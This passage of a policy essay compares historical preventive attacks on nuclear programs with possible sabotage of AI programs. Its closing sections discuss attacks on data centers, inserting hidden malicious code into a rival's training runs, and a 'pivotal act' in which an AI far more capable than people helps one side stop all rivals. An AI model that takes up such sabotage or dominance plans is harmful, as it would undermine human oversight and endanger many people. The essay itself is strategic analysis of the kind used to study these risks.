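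The 1991 war cost the United States little, and inspections cost even less, but the Americans and British then patrolled Iraqi airspace for 12 years. Sanctions ruined Iraq's economy and left civilians with poor health care. Historians still dispute how many people died as a result, because the most widely quoted estimate of child deaths rested on data that the Iraqi government had manipulated.

### Invading after the program had ended

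President George W. Bush said in October 2002 that the evidence showed Iraq was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program", according to the Sun Journal's 2004 report on Duelfer's findings. Inspectors returned to Iraq the next month. In early March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. The United States and Britain invaded two weeks later. Duelfer later told the Senate that the program had ended in 1991, which undercut the main argument for the war, according to RFE/RL.

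The mistake was understandable. In 1991 the same intelligence agencies had discovered that they had missed most of a huge program, and they did not want to be fooled again. Saddam also had a reason not to look completely disarmed, because he wanted Iran, his chief enemy, to think he was strong. American officials could therefore take an empty building as a sign that Iraq had hidden what was there. Inspectors on the ground had reached the right conclusion, but American officials did not believe it.

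By the time the United States withdrew its forces at the end of 2011, nearly 4,500 American troops had died in Iraq. Violence had killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and Congress had provided about $800 billion for the war. The invasion did remove a ruler who would probably have liked to restart the program, but continued inspections might have secured most of that gain with a tiny fraction of the deaths and spending.

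Occupation did not even keep the old equipment under control. Inspectors had tracked much of it for years. Diplomats in Vienna told Dawn that satellite pictures after the invasion showed dozens of former nuclear sites disappearing as people with heavy machinery took down buildings and emptied warehouses. They said the IAEA feared that someone had sold the contents to another country or to militants.

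### Germany in 1945

An American mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how far German nuclear research had progressed. Papers it captured in Strasbourg in late 1944 showed that Germany was far from building a bomb. In April 1945 its members took apart the last German reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch, and dug up uranium cubes that the scientists had buried in a field. Britain then held ten leading German physicists in a country house for six months and secretly recorded their conversations.

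The occupying powers banned Germans from applied nuclear research in 1946. By the time West Germany regained most of its sovereignty in 1955, it had promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, and American troops and weapons protected it from the Soviet Union. An agreement thus replaced occupation within about ten years, and Germany has kept to it ever since.

Germany is a weaker test of occupation than it seems, because its army gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942. The Allies captured a small research effort, which other wartime losses might have ended anyway. The effort it took to defeat Germany also does not show how much it takes to stop a nuclear program, since the Allies would have fought the war even if Germany had no such program.

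The capture also helped the Soviet bomb program. Soviet teams took German scientists and more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds to the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists later said the uranium saved them about a year. The Americans had tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands by bombing a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, in March 1945, before the Soviet army could reach it.

### Libya in 2003

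Libya had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network but had not enriched any uranium. Its officials approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October, American and British authorities had a German-owned ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where they found thousands of centrifuge parts. In December, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. In January 2004, an American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including the bomb design and the most important centrifuge parts.

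The Bush administration credited the Iraq war with Libya's decision to give up its nuclear program. The timing supports this, as does a secondhand report that Gaddafi told the Italian prime minister he had seen what happened in Iraq and was afraid. Others credit years of bargaining. Martin Indyk, who had taken part in secret talks for the Clinton administration, wrote that Libya had already offered to give up its chemical weapons in 1999. UN sanctions had hurt its oil industry, and Gaddafi wanted foreign investment. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, adds that Iran and Iraq at times approached Washington with offers to trade away their nuclear capabilities.

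Bargaining better explains why Libya wanted a deal, but pressure better explains why the deal covered the centrifuges. Libya was still buying them during the 2003 talks, and it let American and British experts see its nuclear sites only after the ship had been caught. The combination of exposure and a credible promise that he could stay in power probably persuaded Gaddafi in the end. Bush's officials had to make that promise to a government that had bombed an American airliner.

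Removing the equipment made Libya's halt durable. When the country fell into civil war in 2011, no faction inherited a centrifuge plant. North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States, which Braut-Hegghammer's brief cites as a success for engagement, left the reactor and its spent fuel in the country. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The Libyan disarmament deal looked worse after 2011, when NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi and the rebels killed him. North Korea's government said publicly that the deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to attack. Any state offered the same terms can now draw that conclusion, which makes consent harder to get.

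### South Africa's own decision

South Africa is the clearest case of a country ending its nuclear weapons program without outsiders forcing it to. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered an end to the program. The government closed its enrichment plant in early 1990, took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed most of the technical papers. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 but did not tell the world about the bombs until March 1993.

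IAEA inspectors had to establish that six bombs had been South Africa's whole arsenal. They compared the uranium the government declared with the plant's daily operating records, visited the old weapons buildings and watched workers fill in the shafts dug for a nuclear test in the Kalahari. The missing papers made this harder, but the government let the inspectors go wherever they asked and found former staff for them to question.

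South Africa still has most of the uranium from its bombs, under safeguards. The stock would be alarming by the standard applied to Iran, but it causes much less concern because no South African government since has shown any wish to use it. Consent can therefore sustain a halt even where the material for a weapon remains.

De Klerk's reasons were largely local. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the white government wanted to end its isolation as it prepared to negotiate with the African National Congress. Some critics suspected that the government also did not want to leave bombs to a black government. Foreign sanctions had contributed to the isolation, but they mainly targeted apartheid. Ending the program therefore took very little effort from outsiders, but they could not have made it happen whenever they wanted.

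### Does Syria count as a halt by bombing?

Syria looks like an exception. Israel bombed its reactor once, in 2007, and Syria never built another, although no foreign army occupied the country and Assad shut inspectors out after one visit. Pierre Razoux, a French analyst quoted in AFP's *IAEA finds tonnes of nuclear material in Syria* (2026), says the raid halted the program.

Discoveries in 2026 make that harder to say with confidence. In July, Syria's new government told the IAEA about a secret site left over from Assad's rule. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there as finished fuel rods, according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026). That was more than enough for the reactor's first load. The agency also identified a fuel plant and a location connected with planned reprocessing. The head of the IAEA said the reactor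 had been "almost completed" when Israel bombed it (Murphy, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

The raid had therefore destroyed the reactor but left the fuel. Assad's government kept the fuel for another 17 years behind walls that the inspectors had to tear down, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). Assad may have been saving it for a second reactor, or he may equally have hidden it because declaring it would have proved that he had lied about the first. The fuel was no use for a bomb without a new reactor, and nobody has reported evidence that Syria began one.

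Syria's civil war also began less than four years after the raid, which limits what the case can show about the raid's lasting effect. Without the war, Assad might have found another supplier or abandoned the project. The raid prevented a plutonium supply that was probably close to starting, but how long it would have held off a determined government is unknown.

Syria weakens the claim about access and consent, because a state that depends on a foreign supplier can go many years without rebuilding even when nobody has searched its territory or won its agreement. But outsiders could confirm that Syria had not rebuilt only once they had both access and consent. The IAEA's board voted unanimously to close its investigation on 9 September 2026, according to Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities*. The record is also biased,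 because an abandoned program in a closed country would look much like a hidden one, so the programs that outsiders can certify as ended are mostly those whose governments or conquerors let them in.

Israel had reportedly threatened to bomb the site where the fuel was. Bombing could have buried or scattered the rods, but nobody could have counted them afterwards. The rods are now under cameras and seals, and Syria will decide whether they stay in the country. By contrast, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Iran's bombed sites were still closed to inspectors that September.

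## How large the advantage was in each case, and the attacks that were never made

The attackers in the cases described so far differed more in what they knew and risked than in the firepower they could use. The table compares them on the four parts of the margin. "Ability to return" includes finding what the target rebuilt.

| Attacker, target and date | Knowledge of the program | Ability to destroy it | Ability to return | Exposure to retaliation | Result |
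|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Poor | Doubtful | Only in a general war | High | None (no attack) |
| Allies, Germany, 1943–44 | Good on Vemork, poor on the rest | Good by sabotage, poor by air | Good | Low (already at war) | Delay to a reactor, probably none to a bomb |
| Israel, Iraq, 1981 | Excellent on the reactor | Excellent | Poor, later sites unknown | Low | Disputed |
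| US-led coalition, Iraq, 1991 | Poor | Excellent at known sites | Excellent, through inspectors | Low | Halt, after inspections |
| Israel, Syria, 2007 | Good on the reactor, poor on the fuel | Excellent | Good, never tested | Moderate | No second reactor, cause disputed |
| United States and Israel, Iran, Stuxnet | Excellent on Natanz | Limited by secrecy | Poor after discovery | Low | Disputed |
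| Israel and United States, Iran, 2025–26 | Excellent at first, worse since | Strong except at the deepest sites | Good but costly | Moderate, then high | Delay of unknown length |

Firepower did not predict the results well. The 1991 coalition had by far the strongest air force in the table up to that date, yet it missed most of Iraq's sites. Israel used a handful of aircraft against Syria and did not have to deal with a second reactor. Several attackers also knew one site extremely well and the rest of the program badly, which was enough to stop the program only if it could not continue without that site.

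Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of the four parts. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were easy to hit, each had a single important building, and both relied on foreign suppliers, so any of these could explain why neither country replaced its reactor.

### Correcting for the attacks that did not happen

Leaders mostly approve the attacks they expect to work, so judging preventive attacks by the famous ones probably makes force look more effective than it would be against a typical program. But states also attack the programs they fear most, and the rulers of those countries may be unusually determined to get a bomb, which would make force look less effective.

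To correct for this, researchers need to include attacks that leaders considered and rejected, as Fuhrmann and Kreps did in their data for 1941 to 2000. They count a state as having seriously considered an attack if its leaders authorised a strike that never took place, if it asked another country to help with one, or if a leader or cabinet-level official privately argued for one. These criteria are broad, so the list includes some plans that were never close to being carried out.

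Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* includes seven pairs of states in which one considered attacking the other's nuclear program before it had an arsenal, but did not attack. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. India three times considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi approved a raid before calling it off at the last minute. Pakistan considered attacking Indian plants in 1984. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help to attack a South African enrichment plant but did not get it. South Korea considered raiding North Korea's reactor site in 1991. The other two cases are American plans against China and North Korea.

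According to Fuhrmann and Kreps, a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking another's nuclear program if the two had a history of violent conflict, the target's government was highly autocratic, or their foreign policy interests differed sharply. Their estimate for violent conflict was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is very likely real but its size is uncertain. Another team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figures, but did not check whether they would hold under different methods.

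The documents fit less well with the finding that fear of retaliation or condemnation does not deter attacks. Fuhrmann writes that Indian officials worried about international condemnation, and American officials held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. The documents and the finding may be compatible, because a state that plans an attack and then drops it out of fear still counts as having considered one. So fear could have little effect on which states plan attacks but a large effect on which carry them out.

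In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their results to Iran. They thought its government fitted the profile of a target, but that an attack was less likely than the news suggested because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with Iran. Israel attacked in 2025, a year after it and Iran had fired on each other's territory. That sequence is consistent with their theory, though it is only one case.

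Their second study, *Attacking the Atom*, adds that the early raids that delayed a program came when international law gives the attacker the least justification. The 16 attacks in that study are much weaker evidence than 16 independent cases would be. The attacks in Fuhrmann's survey hit the programs of only four countries, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr several times as part of a wider campaign against industry. Israel carried out the only two peacetime air raids before 2025, each against a single reactor. Even if both count as successes, an attacker with a 50% chance each time would succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time.

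### The United States and China, 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy wanted to stop China from getting the bomb. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, recalled him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese plants. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that US officials went well beyond talk. Taiwan's government offered commandos, and Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men that far inland without being shot down. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested considering nuclear weapons too.

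China could not strike the United States, although it might have attacked Taiwan or American bases in Asia. The American advantage was weakest in intelligence. Analysts thought that China would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, and that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished. In fact, Baotou made materials for nuclear fuel, China was building its plutonium reactor at Jiuquan, and Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964.

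Three months later Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, set out the case against an attack in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964). He estimated that an attack would put the plants out of operation for four or five years at best. Washington could not be sure it had found them all, and once China had rebuilt, the United States would have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. A more lasting effect would require destroying the research laboratories and probably killing the scientists, though laboratories look like any other building from the air. Johnson also thought a small Chinese arsenal would not threaten American interests enough to justify the risk.

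Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, tried to bring in the Soviet Union, which showed no interest. On 15 September 1964 Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. He was running as the peace candidate in an election weeks away, and he wanted to avoid a war with China.

China tested its first bomb on 16 October. In August, the CIA had still not expected a test before 1965. By the time of the September meeting, Chinese workers had already assembled the device once to check the design, so destroying Baotou and Lanzhou would have come too late to prevent the first bomb. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and note that China did not go on to attack its neighbours as Kennedy had feared.

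### The United States and North Korea, 1994

Thirty years later the United States knew its target much better. Inspectors had visited North Korea's reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, both above ground and within easy reach of American aircraft. The crisis began when the inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. An air raid could have destroyed the plants but not any undeclared plutonium, because nobody outside the country knew where it was.

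The main obstacle was retaliation. Seoul, a city of more than ten million people, lay within range of North Korean artillery. In May 1994 American commanders estimated that the first three months of a war would kill or wound about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops. William Perry, then secretary of defense, later said that the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it", according to Fuhrmann. The government did not have to decide whether to take that risk, because North Korea agreed in October to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

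The freeze lasted eight years, longer than Robert Johnson had expected bombing to delay China. North Korea worked secretly on enrichment during it, and tested a bomb in 2006. The threat of an attack may have helped produce the agreement. If so, American military superiority gained some of those years without a strike.

### Rivals that already had bombs

The Soviet Union had an even larger advantage over China in 1969, but by then China had nuclear weapons. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. Over the next few months Moscow offered talks while hinting at a strike on China's nuclear plants. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) found that China dismissed these hints until late August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Soviet officials had been asking other governments how they would react to a strike. China agreed to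 talks a few weeks later.

Soviet engineers had helped China start its program, so Moscow probably knew more about the sites than Washington had in 1964. It also had far better weapons than China. But China had the largest army in the world, much of it within reach of the border, according to The National Interest's *In 1969, Russia and China Nearly Went to Nuclear War*. Chinese leaders had little confidence that their few bombs would deter an attack and relied mainly on the prospect of a long conventional war, according to Gerson. It is still unclear whether Soviet leaders meant to attack, so it is also unclear why they did not.

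The threats led China to negotiate over the border but did not stop its nuclear program. They also frightened Chinese leaders more than Moscow probably intended. Mao left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history.

Attacks on the programs of nuclear-armed states are extremely rare. The only one in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq's 1991 Scud missile attack on Israel's reactor at Dimona, which missed by a wide margin. Iraq was already under heavy bombardment and had little left to lose. Ten years earlier, Libya had looked for partners to attack Dimona and found none. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons, but Ukraine attacked them because they were firing conventional missiles at its cities.

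Once a rival has bombs, an attacker has to find the weapons as well as the plants. Johnson warned in 1964 that an attack on China after it had built a stockpile would have to cover airfields and missile sites. No state has attempted such an attack on a nuclear-armed rival.

### Does a strong state need to attack?

Debs and Monteiro argue that superiority can stop a program without an attack. A weak state without a powerful ally knows that a stronger enemy could attack it and suffer few losses. The enemy may not have to make a threat, because the weak state can see the danger and give up its program or never start one. States that are strong or well protected can go on to build the bomb. The theory fits several cases well. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea could all inflict heavy losses on an attacker, and all got the bomb, while Iraq, Syria and Libya did not.

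If the theory is right, a list of attacks leaves out the biggest successes of military superiority, which are the programs that nobody began. The theory is hard to test, though. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) identifies each state's enemies and protectors using histories of each case and judgments about which side the nuclear powers would probably have taken in a war. Most of those wars never happened, and a researcher who already knows which programs succeeded may be quicker to judge that those states were well protected.

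The theory does not easily explain weak states that start a nuclear program anyway. Singh (2021), in *The Limits of Military Coercion in Halting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, argues that such a state has already accepted the risk of attack, so further threats are unlikely to make it stop. Its leaders would also look weak at home if they gave in. The most serious objection is that a threat works only if the target believes the attacker's promise that it will be safe once it complies. A state that gives up its program remains as vulnerable as before, and that vulnerability may be why it wanted a bomb.

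Iraq supports Singh's view, since it spent the ten years after the 1981 raid working towards a bomb. Iran partly supports both sides. It had no bomb by December 2026, as Debs and Monteiro had predicted, but it enriched uranium to 60% despite the threat of force, and two wars have not clearly ended its program. Debs and Monteiro's theory seems better at predicting which states will get the bomb than which will stop trying.

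Singh allows that a single strike can end a program at an early stage, especially if both the program and the attack are secret, and gives Syria as the only example. Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center brief similarly argues that a state with little infrastructure may decide that rebuilding is not worth the cost, while one that has mastered the whole process has more invested and can recover faster. But states do not seem to attack early, when a strike would work best. Sobek, Foster and Robison found that the risk of armed conflict rises as a state gets closer to acquiring nuclear weapons.

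Singh counts 29 states that have pursued nuclear weapons, of which 19 gave up without building one. Not counting wartime Germany, only Iraq, Iran and Syria came under attack. Most programs therefore ended for other reasons, such as pressure from an ally, a change of government or a reduced threat. In later research, described in MIT's *Stopping the bomb*, Singh identified five strategies that states use against a rival's program. Israel's raids are examples of one, but most states try diplomacy first and threaten violence only as a last resort.

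### Power and poor intelligence

A larger advantage may not make an attack more likely. Robert Schub's *Unfair Fights* studies how unequal power affects preventive conflict over new nuclear programs. A much stronger state can attack with less harm to itself, and may have more to lose by waiting, because even a few bombs would cancel part of its conventional superiority. But it may feel safe enough to tolerate a small arsenal, as Robert Johnson advised in China's case.

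Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe add the problem of intelligence. Their formal model has one state that can invest in a bomb and a rival that sees its efforts and progress only imperfectly. A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. Let p be the chance that the program will produce a bomb, q the chance that an attack would prevent it, B the harm the bomb would do to the attacker, and C the cost of attacking. An attack is worthwhile if:

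p × q × B > C

Suppose B is 10 and C is 2. An attack with an 80% chance of working is worthwhile if the chance of a bomb is above 25%. If hidden sites reduce the attack's chance of success to 40%, that threshold rises to 50%.

Better intelligence therefore improves the estimate of p and increases q. Errors in estimating p can lead to opposite mistakes. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to stop a program that no longer existed. In 1949 and 1964 it expected to have more time than it had.

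### What attackers most often lacked

Across these cases, what attackers most often lacked was knowledge of the rival's program. The United States lacked it against the Soviet Union and China, the coalition lacked it in Iraq, and Israel lost it after destroying Osirak. Attackers know less about Iran's program now than they did in June 2025. Poor knowledge also explains much of the difficulty of attacking again, since in most cases the attacker still had the aircraft. Destroying a known target was a serious problem mainly for the Americans in the 1940s, for Stuxnet's designers, who had to stay hidden, and for anyone attacking Iran's deepest sites.

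Exposure to retaliation mattered more in the cases where no attack was made. It weighed heavily on American decisions about the Soviet Union and North Korea, and probably on the Soviet decision about China. This difference is partly due to selection. Leaders can count an enemy's divisions and guns beforehand and decide not to attack, but they have no way to tell how many nuclear plants they have failed to find. Those who do attack have therefore likely judged the risk of retaliation fairly well but overestimated how much of the program they can reach.

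## What carries over from nuclear programs to AI programs

A state that is behind in AI might sabotage the leader's project before it produces something the state could not resist. A state or company that is ahead might carry out a pivotal act, using its lead to keep everyone else from catching up. How much either could learn from the nuclear record depends on whether an AI program has a part like the Osirak reactor, which an attacker can find and destroy and the owner cannot soon replace.

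### The parts of an AI program

A developer trains a leading model by running many thousands of specialised chips in data centers for weeks or months. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The finished model is a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it.

| Part | Is it a bottleneck? | How visible is it? | How fast can the owner replace it? |
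|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and their machines | Yes, for new chips | Very | Several years |
| Chips already in use | Yes, in large numbers | Only when massed together | Months or years, sooner by taking chips from other work |
| Data centers | Partly, because work can move | Very, at the largest sites | Months to a few years |
| Electric power | Yes, at the largest sites | Very | Days to years, depending on the equipment |
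| Trained models | No, once copies exist | Hardly | Almost at once from a copy |
| Methods | No | Partly, through publications | Nothing to replace |
| People | Partly | Many are publicly known | Years for the best |

Chip factories are the part of an AI program most like the bottleneck in a nuclear program. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) lists their number and capacity among the limits on AI, along with the supply of advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best AI chips, and it buys its most advanced lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But destroying the factories would not affect chips already in use, just as bombing Iran's enrichment plants did not destroy its enriched uranium. It would also hurt American developers, who depend on TSMC too.

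A supplier can exploit this bottleneck without bombs, as France could have by withholding Osirak's fuel. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. China has less computing power than the United States, which IAPS notes might keep it from competing even with the same models. Still, the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones.

Large data centers are much easier to find than modern enrichment plants. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 of these chips fills about 1,400 racks, weighs nearly 2,000 tonnes and needs roughly 170 megawatts, not counting cooling. Such a cluster is much harder to hide than Iran's 60% uranium, which Iran could have moved in a few trucks. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* notes that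 an attacker can shut down a large cluster by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. Iranian state media have already claimed that Iran's Revolutionary Guards targeted a facility in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

The owner could recover from such an attack faster than from the loss of a chip factory. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), permits, queues for grid connections, transmission bottlenecks and equipment shortages slow the construction of new data centers. A government could waive the permits after an attack, but it would still need scarce equipment such as transformers. In the meantime, it could take over chips that had been serving ordinary customers. Wildeford and Delaney also point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers could move training to other sites. Losing the largest site might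 therefore set a program back by much less time than the site took to build.

Trained models are far harder to destroy than nuclear facilities. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. According to oiip's *The Great AI Game*, open models consistently close the gap to the best ones within months.

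Models that companies keep secret can also spread. AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025; RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House) that leading companies are far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their work. Researchers also publish many of their methods and take unpublished ones with them when they change jobs.

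The Hoover paper puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds, so killing some of them might slow a program more than the killings in Iran slowed enrichment, which depended on thousands of people. But AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading companies. As that share rises, a program will depend less on its engineers and more on the chips that run those systems.

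An AI program's data centers are as conspicuous as the wartime works at Oak Ridge, but its product is even easier to copy than a bomb design. An attack on data centers can slow the training of stronger models but leaves existing ones intact. If a dangerous AI would have to be far more capable than today's models, the attack might cause a long delay. If widely copied models are already close to that level, the attack would come late, like bombing centrifuges after the uranium has been enriched to 20%, when most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips, so destroying a given number of chips will achieve less each year.

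### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a policy of deterrence based on the vulnerability of data centers. The policy is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a government that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might first secretly corrupt its training runs and then attack its data centers. Knowing this, each government would hold back.

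A state only has to make a credible threat to disrupt a rival's program. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, hope to delay a destabilizing race for some years, until states can verify an agreement. They argue that the largest data centers are too big and produce too much heat to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a program against all of this would take time and money that its owner needs for the race.

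The nuclear record is more encouraging for Hendrycks and Khoja's modest aim than for a permanent halt. Attackers have repeatedly broken important equipment, and this has sometimes gained them months or years. But Hendrycks and Khoja compared their policy to American action against Iran's nuclear program in September 2025, when the losses from the June campaign still looked small. Losses in the 2026 war have been far greater. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

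Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, doubts that the threat is credible at all. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he repeats an argument he first made with two RAND colleagues, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is compatible with Hendrycks and Khoja's picture of a few exposed sites, because wrecking the largest data centers would interrupt a project, but stopping it would also require dealing with the many smaller sites that could take over the work. Software sabotage might reach more of these sites at once. IAPS suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or just claim to have done so, leaving the United States unable to trust its own models for sensitive work. Stuxnet similarly led managers at Natanz to stop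 trusting their instruments.

Mazarr and his colleagues also see no obvious point at which to attack. Inspectors can compare a stock of uranium with the IAEA's threshold, but nobody has a similar measure of dangerous AI. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one warning sign, a large fleet of AI systems developing the next generation without human help. They write that most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, so rivals would have time to act. Wildeford and Delaney expect progress to come in steps too small for any one to justify a war. AI already does a growing share of research, which supports their objection because it is hard to tell when people have stopped contributing.

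A rival would have to see these changes from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a rival could miss an advance that leads to dominance or mistake ordinary work for a threat. American intelligence made the first mistake about the Soviet nuclear program in 1949 and the second about Iraq's in 2003. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal does not yet meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. For example, no rival has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response.

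Another objection is that a government that gives in loses its project, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well keep going and hope that no attack comes. Mazarr adds that whoever gets to superintelligence first might be able to block the other side's attack, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that early, limited sabotage would show it how serious its rivals were. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it does less to show that the threat alone would stop one. The nuclear cases give little reason for confidence that it would. Soviet threats in 1969 pushed China to negotiate over the border but did not end its weapons program.

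IAPS's Oscar Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought it 60% likely that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then 60% likely that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three steps happen. The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates, since 80% for each step would give 51%. Most attackers of nuclear programs aimed for much more than the six-month delay in the second step.

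### Who would attack, and why

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) assess how likely such attacks are in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They judge the probability of war low in absolute terms, and think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

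The nuclear record broadly fits this second judgment. The United States had the bomb when its officials considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese programs, and Israel is widely believed to have had it before it bombed Osirak. Egypt, which planned to attack Dimona in 1967, and Iran, which raided Osirak in 1980, are exceptions, since neither had nuclear weapons. Countries with nuclear weapons also tend to have better air forces, which may partly explain the pattern, so it does not prove that the monopoly itself made them readier to attack.

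The low overall probability of a preventive attack depends on what leaders believe. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes the revised version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which finds the danger greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders also have to think that an attack would work with tolerable consequences, and the risk depends too on whether they believe conflict with the rival is inevitable. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side faces total defeat. If leaders come to agree with him, they will have less reason to attack.

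In the RAND and Perry World House volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Code is harder to count than missiles because a developer can copy it, hide it or show only part of it. Kreps thinks a faster race might be safer if governments could see enough of each other's progress. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because developers in a hurry are tempted to cut corners on safety. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, which leaves governments little time to learn how to assess each other's programs.

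Karl Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues against dismissing small attacks. Some ways of attacking an AI project cost so little that a government might try one even with a poor chance of success, and it might also expect to escape blame. But attacks subtle enough to hide tend to do less damage, as Stuxnet's designers found. Mueller also notes that China might not want to stop American research. It could let the Americans go first, steal the results and try to put them to better use.

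Mueller advises making attacks less attractive by protecting the program, threatening to retaliate and reassuring the rival. Protection can make reassurance harder, because a well-protected AI project may look like a bid for dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favours making American AI more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. Mazarr similarly recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because the policy they propose needs each side to remain vulnerable.

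Nuclear programs changed in the direction Mazarr recommends. Iraq dispersed its work after 1981, and Iran moved centrifuge assembly under a mountain after 2020. If AI developers do the same, the large exposed data centers of 2026 may be a temporary weakness, like the single reactor on which the first Soviet bomb depended. Hendrycks and colleagues expect hardening to take years, so an attacker who wanted to use this weakness would have to act fairly soon. Anyone planning a pivotal act, however, has to wait for the necessary AI, and rivals may have dispersed by then.

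### Can greater intelligence make up the difference?

Strong attackers of nuclear programs mostly lacked enough knowledge of the target, the ability to keep attacking, or the willingness to bear retaliation. Advocates of a pivotal act are counting on an attacker with something none of them had, an AI far more capable than people. Whether the nuclear record applies to such an attacker depends on why the earlier ones lacked what they did.

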